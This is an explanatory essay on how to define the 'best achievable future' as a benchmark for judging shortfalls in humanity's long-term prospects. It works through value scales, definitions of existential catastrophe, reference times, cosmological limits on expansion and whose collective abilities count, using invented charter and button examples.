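# The best achievable future: from when, by whom and on what knowledge

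## What must be settled before a future can be said to fall short

The best achievable future is the most valuable way that history could go, given what some agent can bring about from some moment onward. Writers on humanity's long-term prospects use it to measure how far an actual or expected future falls short. The comparison matters most when a future looks acceptable. A civilisation that avoids extinction, ends poverty and lasts for a million years might still achieve only a small part of the value it could have achieved. Anyone who claims this must explain in what sense the civilisation could have achieved more.

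An outcome is one complete way the future could unfold. The benchmark is the value of the best achievable future. The shortfall is the gap between the benchmark and the value that people reach, or can expect to reach.

### A scale for the value of futures

Calling futures better or worse ranks them but doesn't show how far apart they are. The usual way to turn a ranking into numbers is to compare gambles. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, takes this approach. It counts one future as more than twice as good as another if a gamble with even chances of the first future and near-term extinction is better than the certainty of the second. It gives guaranteed extinction the value 0, where extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. It gives the value 1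 to a future at a very high percentile of how things could go, though any other positive number, such as 100, would work as well.

If the best achievable future has the value 100 on such a scale, a future worth 20 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best future and an 80 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who calls a peaceful and prosperous future "a tenth of what was possible" on this scale must therefore rank it below a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that, for this reason, it is not obvious that most futures fall far short. They add that a person may think a gamble better and still think it wrong to take such a risk on behalf of others.

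Some moral views yield no scale of this kind. The construction requires a ranking that can compare any two prospects and contains no cycles. The ranking must also allow a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, to be outweighed. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two prospects must not change which one ranks higher. A view that declares some futures incomparable fails the first condition, so on that view a shortfall may have no size.

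The zero point must also be settled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves takes the value of humanity's future to be what the world would lose if humanity died out at once and without pain. This leaves out whatever would exist anyway, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet. Zero then represents only the comparison with immediate extinction, so futures full of misery can fall below it. Greaves warns that extinction is a useful yardstick for catastrophe only if early extinction would be enormously bad. That follows naturally if the goodness of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, but it is much less clear on views that give reducing suffering strong priority over happiness.

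If B is the value of the benchmark and V is the value that humanity reaches or expects, the shortfall is B − V, or (B − V)/B as a share of the benchmark. Doubling every value on the scale doubles the difference but leaves the share unchanged, while moving the zero changes the share but not the difference. For example, if B is 100 and V is 20, the shortfall is 80 points, or 80 per cent. If the zero were 100 points lower, at a future much worse than extinction, the same futures would score 200 and 120, and the 80-point shortfall would be 40 per cent. So a percentage shortfall means little unless its user states where the zero lies.

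### "Potential" in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Much of the interest in benchmarks comes from work on existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's long-term future. Greaves observes that most of this literature defines the event through loss of potential. The most-cited wording is probably in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls a risk existential, meaning a risk of such a catastrophe, if it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's wording is shorter: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) takes losing that potential to mean "getting locked into a bad set of futures",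 which may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

Both definitions work only if potential has a size. Ord allows that the destruction may be less than total, provided that "the greater part of our potential is gone", which implies a total amount of potential. Yet Ord reports "a deliberate choice" not to define how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Both remarks appear in Convergence Analysis' 2020 commentary, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, which finds no explicit account of potential in Bostrom's definitions either.

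Whether a future falls short depends partly on the date from which we measure what is achievable. Ord holds that an event that merely locked in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. He compares it to parents' decision not to educate their child. The comparison works because we measure the child's prospects from before the decision. If we measured humanity's potential from after the lock-in, when only the present state is still achievable, the lock-in would destroy none of it.

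It is just as unclear whose abilities determine the potential. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, extends the word to any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. These definitions establish whose future counts, but not who could bring it about. Kritika Maheshwari, reviewing Ord's book in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, takes potential to be what humanity can achieve through the combined actions of every human. Maheshwari then objects to treating humanity as a single agent, because a group agent needs a rational procedure for making decisions and humanity as a whole seems to lack one. A future that requires everyone's cooperation may therefore be open to "humanity" even though no government, company or person has any way to reach it.

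Bostrom takes probability to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. In this sense, an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. But his definition also contains the word "permanent", and whether a loss is permanent depends on what happens later. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives the example of a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid it, but very odd to call it one if humanity does escape and recover. The paper instead defines an existential catastrophe by a loss of expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.

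Bostrom's own estimates show how much these definitions leave open. Bostrom writes that to find the loss from a catastrophe, one must consider "how much value would come to exist in its absence", but the estimates that follow concern what could exist, which may be far more. If a billion people live sustainably on an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years, there will be at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. If future minds run mainly on computers and spread through the reachable universe, the lower bound becomes 10<sup>52</sup> such lives. Counting lives alone, a humanity that stayed on Earth and reached the first figure would fully meet a benchmark set by the first estimate, but would achieve only one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of a benchmark set by the second.

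Greaves gives three precise definitions of potential, two of them from a note in Ord's book. Potential might be the value of the best future that remains possible, the expected value of the future as things stand, or the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. The third differs from the second only in leaving out the mistakes that people will probably make.

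### Four choices, and what the benchmark is for

Anyone who sets a benchmark has to make four choices, and it helps to make them in a fixed order. The reference time comes first, because it determines which futures are accessible, meaning that an agent can still bring them about. The second choice is the agent, which may be a person, a state, a coalition or humanity acting together. The third is how to treat the agent's later conduct, which moral philosophers have long disputed. *Probabilism*, a paper about this dispute, states the two sides in terms of obligation. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do its part in the best course open to it over time, while actualists hold that what it would in fact do later bears on what it ought to do. The fourth choice is whether to judge ex ante, on the information available before the outcome, or ex post, with the outcome known.

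The right starting point, actor and state of knowledge can depend on what the benchmark is for. Someone deciding what to do can act only from now on, with their own powers and on the evidence they have, so a benchmark that assumes more cannot guide them. A critic of a past decision has reason to start from when it was made, even though the options available then no longer are. Bostrom similarly allows the measure of value to vary with the question. He says a particular decision-maker's preferences may be the proper standard for advising them, while questions about society's priorities call for an ethical standard.

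When causes are compared on a common measure, the choice of benchmark can change the result a great deal. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares work on surviving this century with work on making the future better if humanity does survive. In his illustration, the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and a surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, which is 2 per cent of the benchmark. Making every surviving future as good as the best would add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, which is 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. If the benchmark were a fifth as high, perhaps because a less powerful agent could never reach the top, the same surviving future would be worth half of it. The two gains would then be 10 and 40 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 36 to 4.

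A choice between two particular actions may not require the best achievable future as a benchmark. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), compare an action with wasting the time or money available. They describe a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a surviving future without that government is worth 100, refusing it gives 0.99 × 100 = 99 and accepting it gives 95. The government is worse by 4 points, whatever the best achievable future is worth. The benchmark is needed to judge how much better the future could still be, or how much value people have squandered.

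### The charter example

An invented case, small enough to work out in full, shows how the four choices affect the answer. Humanity must adopt a permanent charter, a founding law that no later generation can repeal. There are two drafts, A and B, and exactly one of them is right, in the sense that the world would go much better under it. On the evidence available, A is the right one with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Humanity can commit to a draft now, or it can wait until it learns which draft is right and adopt one then. Waiting costs a tenth of the value of whatever follows. With extinction at 0, the outcomes have these values:

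| | A is right (0.6) | B is right (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to A now | 100 | 20 |
| Commit to B now | 20 | 100 |
| Wait, then adopt A | 90 | 18 |
| Wait, then adopt B | 18 | 90 |

Committing to A now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 in expectation, and committing to B now is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52. Waiting has no single value yet, because learning which charter is right does not guarantee that humanity will adopt it. A powerful faction might prefer the wrong one.

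Suppose humanity commits to B at once, but A was right, and the resulting world is worth 20. How far short does that world fall?

In hindsight, the best option was to commit to A, which would have yielded 100, so the shortfall is 80. On the knowledge available at the time, and counting only the two immediate commitments, humanity chose an option worth 52 over one worth 68, so the shortfall is 16. If B had turned out to be right, that shortfall would still be 16, but the shortfall in hindsight would be zero. If humanity had waited and then adopted A, it would have reached 90, 70 more than it got. If it had waited and still adopted B, it would have reached 18, 2 less than it got.

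The answer also depends on the agent and the date. A single delegate who voted for A, and whose vote could not have changed the result, had no way to reach anything better than 20, so that delegate's shortfall is 0. For humanity as a whole, the shortfall is also 0 when measured from the day after the adoption, because the charter is permanent and the best future still accessible is worth 20.

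## Choosing the moment from which achievability is judged

A permanent mistake rules out futures that were once achievable. A benchmark computed afterwards excludes them, so humanity can adopt the wrong charter and have no shortfall the next day. Whether this result is right depends on the purpose of the measurement, but it follows from a definition that moral philosophers have worked out in some detail.

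### Accessible worlds

Fred Feldman set out the definition in *Doing the Best We Can* (1986). It relies on possible worlds, which are complete histories of everything that happens, past and future. At any moment, only some worlds are still accessible to an agent. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell 2005) restates Feldman's rule that an agent ought to do something at a given time if, among the worlds accessible to the agent at that time, one in which the agent does it is better than any in which the agent does not. Better worlds that are no longer accessible therefore have no bearing on what the agent ought to do.

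Zimmerman (1995), in *Prima Facie Obligation and Doing the Best One Can*, gives a version that makes the times explicit. Suppose an agent can choose whether to do A, later whether to do B, and later still whether to do C, which makes eight possible worlds. If the best of them contains A, B and C, then at the outset the agent ought to do all three. If the agent skips A, the four worlds that contain A, including the best one, are no longer achievable. What the agent ought to do next depends on the best of the remaining four, which may not contain B.

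Another of Zimmerman's cases shows why the date matters. Matt ought to attend a meeting in Los Angeles. If he doesn't, he ought to attend one in Chicago at the same hour. The plane to Los Angeles leaves first. Before it leaves, Matt can still get to Los Angeles, so his unwillingness to board does not mean he ought to go to Chicago. After it has left without him, he misses the Los Angeles meeting in every accessible world, so he ought to go to Chicago.

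Worlds can also stop being achievable without anyone deciding anything. *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas, 2024) describes an accountant whose company must file its tax return by 5 p.m. At 4:55 its computer network crashes, and the accountant can no longer get the return filed on time.

The set of worlds accessible to an agent can shrink over time but not grow. Nobody can change the past, so a world accessible at noon must match actual history up to noon. That world was already accessible at dawn, because the agent could reach it by doing what they in fact did that morning and then carrying on. Worlds that required a different morning are no longer accessible at noon. The value of the best accessible world can therefore stay the same or fall, but not rise.

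New technology is not an exception, because a world is a whole history. A civilisation without spacecraft cannot leave its planet today, but the history in which it first invents spacecraft and then uses them is already accessible. Luck is a harder case. If a stranger's unforeseeable gift gives an agent new powers, someone with a strict view of what the agent "could bring about" beforehand might say that new worlds have become accessible. The argument holds only if we count such worlds as accessible from the start, because the agent's actions, together with what the stranger was going to do anyway, would have led to them.

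### Now, before the decision, or a fixed date

For someone deciding what to do, the right reference time is now. Once humanity has adopted the wrong charter, a shortfall of zero is the right figure to guide decisions, since no one can do anything to bring about a future worth more than 20. But the shortfall is also zero after any other permanent outcome. After extinction, for instance, the benchmark and the shortfall are both 0. A benchmark set from now therefore cannot distinguish a future that people wasted from one they used well.

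To judge a decision, we have to consider what was achievable just before it. Humanity could then still have waited and adopted A, for a value of 90, so the shortfall is 70. Committing to A at once would have yielded 100, but humanity could have chosen it only by betting on incomplete evidence. The 90 was available whichever draft turned out to be right, provided humanity acted on what it learned. Whether to use 90 or 100 depends on whether we judge with foresight or hindsight. Either way, there is a loss that the benchmark from now leaves out.

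Ordinary moral judgement needs the earlier date too. In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (first published in 1976), Smith (2022) considers a teacher who owes students a list on Wednesday but by then cannot provide it. If duties require ability and we judge only from Wednesday, the teacher violates no duty by failing to provide the list. Smith argues that even if some duties survive the loss of ability, the best available account of them also has to attach times to moral statements.

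Greaves finds a similar problem in judging catastrophes. Suppose that a regime took permanent control of the world in 2010 and that everyone has known this ever since. The takeover makes the future no worse than expected on the evidence available in 2023, because people's expectations already include it. Greaves suggests that one solution is to call the takeover a catastrophe relative to the time it occurred, but not relative to 2023.

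A fixed historical date serves a third purpose, which is to put several decisions, or several generations, on one scale. Suppose that humanity waits, learns that A is right and adopts B anyway, ending with a future worth 18. The best world open at each stage, given that A was right, is as follows:

| Reference time | Best accessible world | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Before humanity decides whether to wait | 100 | 82 |
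| After waiting, before adopting a draft | 90 | 72 |
| After adopting B | 18 | 0 |

The middle row is suitable for judging the adoption alone. The top row is suitable for a historian who wants to know how the whole episode went, because it includes both the 10 points lost by waiting and the 72 lost by adopting B, a total of 82. How much of such a loss was due to mistakes and how much to bad luck is a separate question. The fixed date also prevents a generation from improving its score by destroying options. If each generation were measured against the best future still achievable when it finished, the most destructive generation would score as well as the most careful one.

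However, a fixed date is informative only if the agent in question already existed and could act at that time. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far a signal sent from our location could ever travel. Light that left at the Big Bang could eventually have reached matter that is now 62.9 billion light years away. Light that leaves today can reach only matter that is now within 16.5 billion light years, a sphere with about 2 per cent of the original volume. A benchmark dated to the Big Bang would therefore count about 98 per cent of the reachable universe as lost before anyone existed who could have reached it.

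### How fast the benchmark falls with delay

The best accessible future gets worse as time passes, even if humanity makes no irreversible choice. Two estimates of the rate exist, and they measure different losses.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Bostrom assumes that very advanced technology could draw 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second from the resources of each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup>. The supercluster could then run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> per second. For readers who doubt that computers could run minds,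 Bostrom also considers 10<sup>10</sup> biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives per second.

To turn these numbers into lost value, Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that a life does not count for less because many other happy people exist, and that value does not count for less because it comes later. Bostrom argues that the last two assumptions can be weakened, since the conclusion would still hold if only some significant part of what is good added up in this way, or if later goods were discounted somewhat.

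Despite such figures, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small share of the total. A reduction of one percentage point in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is one per cent of a billion.

Ord's estimate concerns the galaxies that move out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so there is a distance beyond which nothing sent from here today will ever arrive. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* and Ord place this boundary at the same point, a redshift of about 1.8, where redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a famous telescope image, have already crossed it, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes. About 20 billion galaxies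 remain within reach, and roughly three leave every year. As a share of the reachable volume, the annual loss is about one part in 5 billion. Ord gives these losses for longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
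| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the acceleration has a constant density. They also assume that no other civilisation is in the way and that spacecraft can keep up a roughly constant fraction of the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed, humanity could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed, but the shares in the table are nearly the same for any speed above 2 per cent of light speed. Reading the table as a loss of value requires the further assumption that value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached.

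By this measure, waiting loses far less value than in the charter example. Losing a tenth of the reachable galaxies would take roughly half a billion years. If humanity needed a thousand years to learn which charter was right, and losing galaxies was the only harm from waiting, the delay would reduce the value by about one part in 5 million. The outcome humanity could secure by waiting would be worth 99.99998 instead of 90. Ord similarly reasons that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people achieve in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. In *The Precipice*, he had already argued that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters", however many galaxies it represents.

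The two estimates differ on what happens to resources that nobody is using. Bostrom counts starlight that falls on empty space as value lost for good. Ord points out that stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent. If a civilisation could exploit a source like that, the starlight lost before it arrived would hardly matter. Ord also notes that erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and that the universe will go on cooling for more than a trillion years. A civilisation that wanted to do as much computing as possible might therefore save its energy until the universe was colder, though other researchers have disputed the idea and no known hardware works at such temperatures. If Ord is right about either point, a century's delay would mostly postpone the lives that Bostrom counts,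 and the lasting loss would be the galaxies that moved out of reach in the meantime.

Recent observations, largely from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the expansion of the universe, have cast some doubt on the assumption that dark energy is constant. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports that the DESI team's results favour changing dark energy by between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data the team included. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits a simple model in which dark energy has recently weakened. Given the chosen data and starting assumptions, the model yields a 93.8 per cent probability that dark energy is of a kind that would eventually reverse the expansion and make the universe collapse. If the universe will collapse, the time left before then might be the main limit on the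 best achievable future.

The signal may also be misleading. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe in which matter is unevenly spread but which constant dark energy describes well on average. One of 20 simulated observers inferred values consistent with DESI's. Unevenness could therefore produce such a result, though it did so rarely in this small sample.

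Ord's rates would hold under some revisions of the standard model but not others. If dark energy weakens but the expansion keeps accelerating, the results would be roughly similar. If the acceleration stops, there may be no limit on how many galaxies humanity can reach. If dark energy is stronger than the standard model allows, the expansion would eventually tear atoms apart, and civilisation might have much less time. The figure of one part in 5 billion a year is therefore a good estimate if the standard model holds, but may be wrong if it doesn't.

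### The best future still open as a measure of potential

The value of the best accessible future closely resembles the first definition of potential that Greaves takes from Ord's book, the value of the best future that remains possible. On that definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically lowers this value. One advantage is that the definition doesn't need the word "permanent", which Bostrom includes in his, because possible futures can disappear but not return, so every loss of potential is irreversible. The definition also gives a sensible result for the charter. If A is right, adopting B reduces the value of the best possible future from 100 to 20 and so destroys four-fifths of humanity's potential.

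Greaves raises two objections. The first is that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Two people who would have met at a party, and might have begun a lifelong relationship there, could still meet some other way if one of them skips it. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If such possibilities count, the best possible future is the same after extinction as before it, and no event is an existential catastrophe.

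This objection has less force against Feldman's notion. A world is accessible only if an agent can bring it about, and nobody can bring about a convenient quantum fluctuation. After extinction there are no human agents left, so no world is accessible to humanity. Defining potential by what an agent can do, instead of by what might conceivably happen, removes the most far-fetched cases.

Greaves's other objection is harder to avoid. It uses a case like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's totalitarian regime, in which people have about a 1 per cent chance of ever overthrowing the dictatorship. Suppose a successful revolt would lead to a future worth 100, and the world will otherwise be worth 10. The best future still open is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential. Yet after the takeover there is a 99 per cent chance that the world will be worth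 only 10. Greaves concludes that the takeover is still an existential catastrophe, despite the small chance of escape.

An obvious repair is to count a future as open only if it is likely enough. If it must have at least a 5 per cent chance, the successful revolt does not count, so the takeover lowers humanity's potential from 100 to 10, which seems right. Greaves considers a distinction between "bare" and "live" possibilities, but replies that it would have to depend on the size of the probabilities, which leads naturally to using expected value instead.

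But the cut-off gives strange results in nearby cases. If the chance of a successful revolt were 4 per cent, potential would be 10, and if it were 6 per cent, potential would be 100, although the expected values are almost the same, at 13.6 and 15.4. Yet an event that cut the chance of the good future from 90 per cent to 6 per cent would leave potential at 100, although the expected value would fall from 91 to 15.4. Moving the cut-off would only move the problem to other cases. With a cut-off of half a per cent, the original dictatorship would again destroy no potential.

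Applying the cut-off to individual futures also causes a problem, because every future is extremely unlikely when described in enough detail, so none would pass. We can avoid this by asking for the highest value that humanity has at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching or exceeding. Potential is then a percentile of the possible values, and it no longer matters how finely we divide up the futures. But the sudden jumps remain, and losses of potential would no longer be irreversible, which was the feature that made this reading attractive. If the regime weakened and the chance of a successful revolt rose from 1 to 10 per cent, a future that had counted as closed would open again.

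A probability cut-off can still be useful for setting a benchmark that excludes extremely unlikely futures. But it is a poor way to measure what a catastrophe destroys, because most of the harm may come from changes in probability that don't cross the cut-off.

Feldman's notion suggests another way to treat the dictatorship, by asking why the chance of escape is only 1 per cent. If a revolt would succeed only through a freak failure of the regime's technology, nobody can bring about the better future. But if the chance is low because too few people are likely to rebel at the same time, humanity acting together could overthrow the regime. The future worth 100 is then accessible to humanity, though not to any one dissident.

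## Choosing whose powers count

The best achievable future depends on who is to achieve it. Humanity acting together, for example, might be able to overthrow a dictatorship that no single dissident could. The widest of the four main candidates is what Bostrom calls Earth-originating intelligent life, which covers humans and any artificial successors. Humanity acting together is narrower because it excludes those successors. A coalition, such as an alliance of states or the companies that have signed an agreement, is narrower still, and a single government, company or person is the narrowest. The claim that "we" are on course for a tenth of what we could have achieved may be true of one of these agents but not another.

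### Humanity as a group agent

Ord's account of potential relies on the combined actions of all humans, who together have far more power than any one person. Ord (2019) said in a talk that illness or war may disrupt an individual life, but humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control".

In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari objects that humanity lacks the decision procedure a group agent needs. Philosophers with otherwise different views of group agents commonly accept this requirement, so the objection doesn't depend on any one theory of group agency.

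Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent" and struggles to act together even when it obviously must. Ord replies that companies and countries have the same difficulty, yet we still talk about their interests and priorities. Ord takes humanity's perspective in order to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together.

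The comparison with companies is weak, since a company has a board whose vote settles what it will do, and humanity has no equivalent. But Ord's question about what people could accomplish together doesn't require humanity to be an agent. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher distinguishes group agents from unstructured groups, which are not agents but whose members can still act jointly. For example, six strangers on a beach can lift a boat off a trapped swimmer without any formal organization.

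Philosophers call this joint ability. On one account, two people are jointly able to do something if each can do a part, the parts are compatible and together produce the result, and the two people could in principle combine them on purpose. Joint ability comes in degrees. If a group is very unlikely to bring the parts together, its ability may be too slight to give it a duty, even though the result is still possible.

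Some philosophers go further and hold that a group without agency can have abilities but not obligations, because obligations are supposed to guide action and only an agent can follow guidance. If they are right, Maheshwari's objection counts against blaming or advising humanity, but not against a benchmark, which requires only that humanity have the ability.

Humanity may also become more of an agent than it is now. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that humanity controls its collective actions too little to count as autonomous today, because states answer to no common authority. But the paper also describes mechanisms that have sometimes achieved global change, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sandberg thinks humanity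 might eventually integrate enough to act as one agent, perhaps with the help of artificial intelligence that shares its values. Maheshwari likewise suggests asking how humanity could become a group agent.

Such steps matter for the benchmark because a future that depends on a world institution nobody has built yet is already accessible if people can jointly build the institution and then use it, as with spacecraft. But the value of that future must account for the time and effort needed to build the institution.

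A further difficulty is that Ord's humanity includes every generation: the hundred billion people who came before us, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote in 2020, and everyone still to come. The dead can no longer do anything, so a benchmark can count only the powers of people alive at the reference time or later. People alive today also cannot negotiate with the unborn. A mistake by our descendants is the agent's own later failure if the agent is humanity across all later generations, but if the agent is the present generation, the mistake is something other people do, which the agent can only try to predict and influence.

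### What a group can do that its members cannot

The philosopher Donald Regan devised a small case that separates the powers of a group from those of its members. Two people each have a button, and neither can influence whether the other pushes. The outcomes have these values:

| | Second person pushes | Second person does not push |
|---|---|---|
| First person pushes | 10 | 0 |
| First person does not push | 0 | 6 |

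Suppose neither person pushes, and the outcome is worth 6. Each has done the best they could given what the other did, since pushing alone would have reduced the value to 0. Each person's shortfall is therefore zero when measured separately, but their joint shortfall is 4, because pushing together would have produced an outcome worth 10.

Regan took the case to show a flaw in act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it produces the best outcome available to the agent. Everyone can do what the view requires while the group produces a worse outcome than it could have. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, replies that act consequentialists can apply their view to sets of acts as well as single ones. Your act is part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. If neither of us pushes, each of us acts rightly but we together act wrongly.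 Parfit points out that these verdicts are consistent, just as several people can each be weak but together be strong.

Likewise, naming a benchmark's agent determines whose conduct is open to choice, and everyone else's conduct becomes part of the circumstances.

Parfit imagines outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. Two people who don't press their buttons are on a low peak, where either would go downhill by moving alone. In other cases people stand in a flat valley, where one person's move makes no difference but several people moving together would reach higher ground.

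For example, suppose a benefit worth 100 requires help from at least 60 of 100 people. If nobody helps, no individual could have changed the result, so the individual shortfalls add up to 0 while the group's shortfall is 100. If 59 people help, each of the remaining 41 could have secured the whole benefit by helping. Their individual shortfalls then add up to 4,100, although the group's shortfall is still 100. So we cannot find a group's shortfall by adding up its members' shortfalls. A better result may also have been possible even if nobody could have done better alone.

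What a group can achieve also depends on whether its members can communicate. In a rescue case from Parfit, two people each choose plan A, B or C. They save nine lives if both choose A, ten if both choose B or both choose C, and none if their choices differ. If they can talk, they will agree on B or C. Without talking, they have no way to tell B from C, and if each picks one of the two at random, they will match half the time and save five lives on average. Parfit expects them to choose A instead, because it stands out as the only plan of its kind, and so save nine. The benchmark is therefore ten lives if the pair can talk and nine if they cannot, provided A stands out to both of them.

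A benchmark for a whole group also assumes cooperation from members who don't want to cooperate. If we count the combined actions of every human, the best future remains accessible even under a dictatorship that no revolt could defeat, because its rulers could choose to give up power. To say that the regime has destroyed what people can achieve, we have to leave out its rulers and ask what a coalition of everyone else could do.

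### How to treat everyone outside the agent

Unless the agent includes everyone whose conduct matters, the benchmark needs an assumption about what the others will do. The assumption can be that they will cooperate, that they will act as the agent forecasts, or that they might do anything.

The benchmark in Regan's case differs with each assumption. With full cooperation, it is 10. If one person thinks the other will push with probability q, pushing is worth 10q and not pushing is worth 6(1 − q), so pushing is better if q is above 3/8. If q is one half, pushing is worth 5 and not pushing is worth 3, so the benchmark is 5. If the other person might do anything, neither choice can guarantee more than 0.

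Coalition logic, which studies what groups can bring about, uses the strictest of these standards. A coalition has the power to bring about a result if its members have some combination of actions that produces it whatever everyone else does. In Regan's case, the two people together can bring about an outcome worth 10, but neither can alone.

Under these definitions, no agent can guarantee more value than it can expect on a forecast, or expect more than it could reach if everyone cooperated. This is because an average cannot be lower than the worst case or higher than the best.

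Adding members to a coalition also never lowers its benchmark. If the benchmark is what the coalition can guarantee, the original members can act as before and secure the same result whatever the newcomers do. If it rests on a forecast, the enlarged coalition can have the newcomers do the most useful of the things it had expected them to do. So a critic can make a shortfall look larger by choosing a larger coalition, and a defendant can make it look smaller by choosing a smaller one. Either choice may be legitimate, but it needs a reason.

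The forecast is usually the right basis for a decision, because guarantees are too pessimistic for most purposes. A driver could guarantee almost nothing if all the other drivers wanted to hit their car, but it is still reasonable to drive. A guarantee makes more sense against an opponent who will look for the most harmful reply, or when the agent has no basis for a forecast.

Predicting what people will do raises a separate problem when they are also trying to do the right thing. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, observes that a person's options often depend on what others will do, which depends partly on what those others think they ought to do, so "moral reasons partly shape the world to which we are reacting". In Regan's case, an adviser who predicted that neither person would push, and therefore told both not to, could make the prediction come true. If the adviser instead told both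 to push and they listened, the prediction would be wrong and the outcome would be worth 10.

A benchmark based on a forecast therefore suits private advice to one actor, but when the advice is public and meant for many actors, the benchmark may treat as fixed the conduct that the advice could change.

### Two blocs and one charter

The charter example gives three different benchmarks once humanity is divided. Suppose there are two blocs, and the first to commit to a draft binds them both. Bloc 1 moves first. If it waits, bloc 2 immediately decides whether to commit or wait. Nobody yet knows which draft is right, so committing to draft A is still worth 68, and committing to draft B 52. If both blocs wait, they learn which draft is right. Assume here that they then adopt it, which gives 90.

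Bloc 1 forecasts that, if it waits, bloc 2 will also wait with probability 0.5 and will commit to A with probability 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 68 = 79 to bloc 1. But bloc 2 could in principle commit to B, so waiting guarantees bloc 1 only 52. Committing to A at once guarantees it 68, because bloc 2 then has no say.

| Assumption about bloc 2 | Value if bloc 1 waits | Value if bloc 1 commits to A | Benchmark |
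|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 2 cooperates | 90 | 68 | 90 |
| Bloc 2 acts as bloc 1 forecasts | 79 | 68 | 79 |
| Bloc 2 might make any move | 52 at worst | 68 | 68 |

If bloc 1 commits to A at once, the result is 22 points below what the two blocs could have achieved together, 11 below what bloc 1 could have expected by waiting, and no lower than what it could guarantee. If its leaders defended the decision by saying that they could not rely on bloc 2, they would contradict their own forecast that bloc 2 would never choose B.

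A different forecast could justify them. Suppose bloc 2 would commit to B whenever it didn't wait. If there were an even chance that bloc 2 would wait, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 52 = 71 to bloc 1, which is still better than 68. If that chance fell below about 42 per cent, committing to A would be better. A bloc that rushed and its critics may therefore be disagreeing about how likely the other bloc was to wait, and what it would have done otherwise.

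An enforceable agreement to wait would also be worth 11 points to bloc 1, the difference between 90 and 79, so bloc 1 should be willing to give up as much as 11 points to get one. It should give up far less for a statement of good intentions that left the forecast unchanged.

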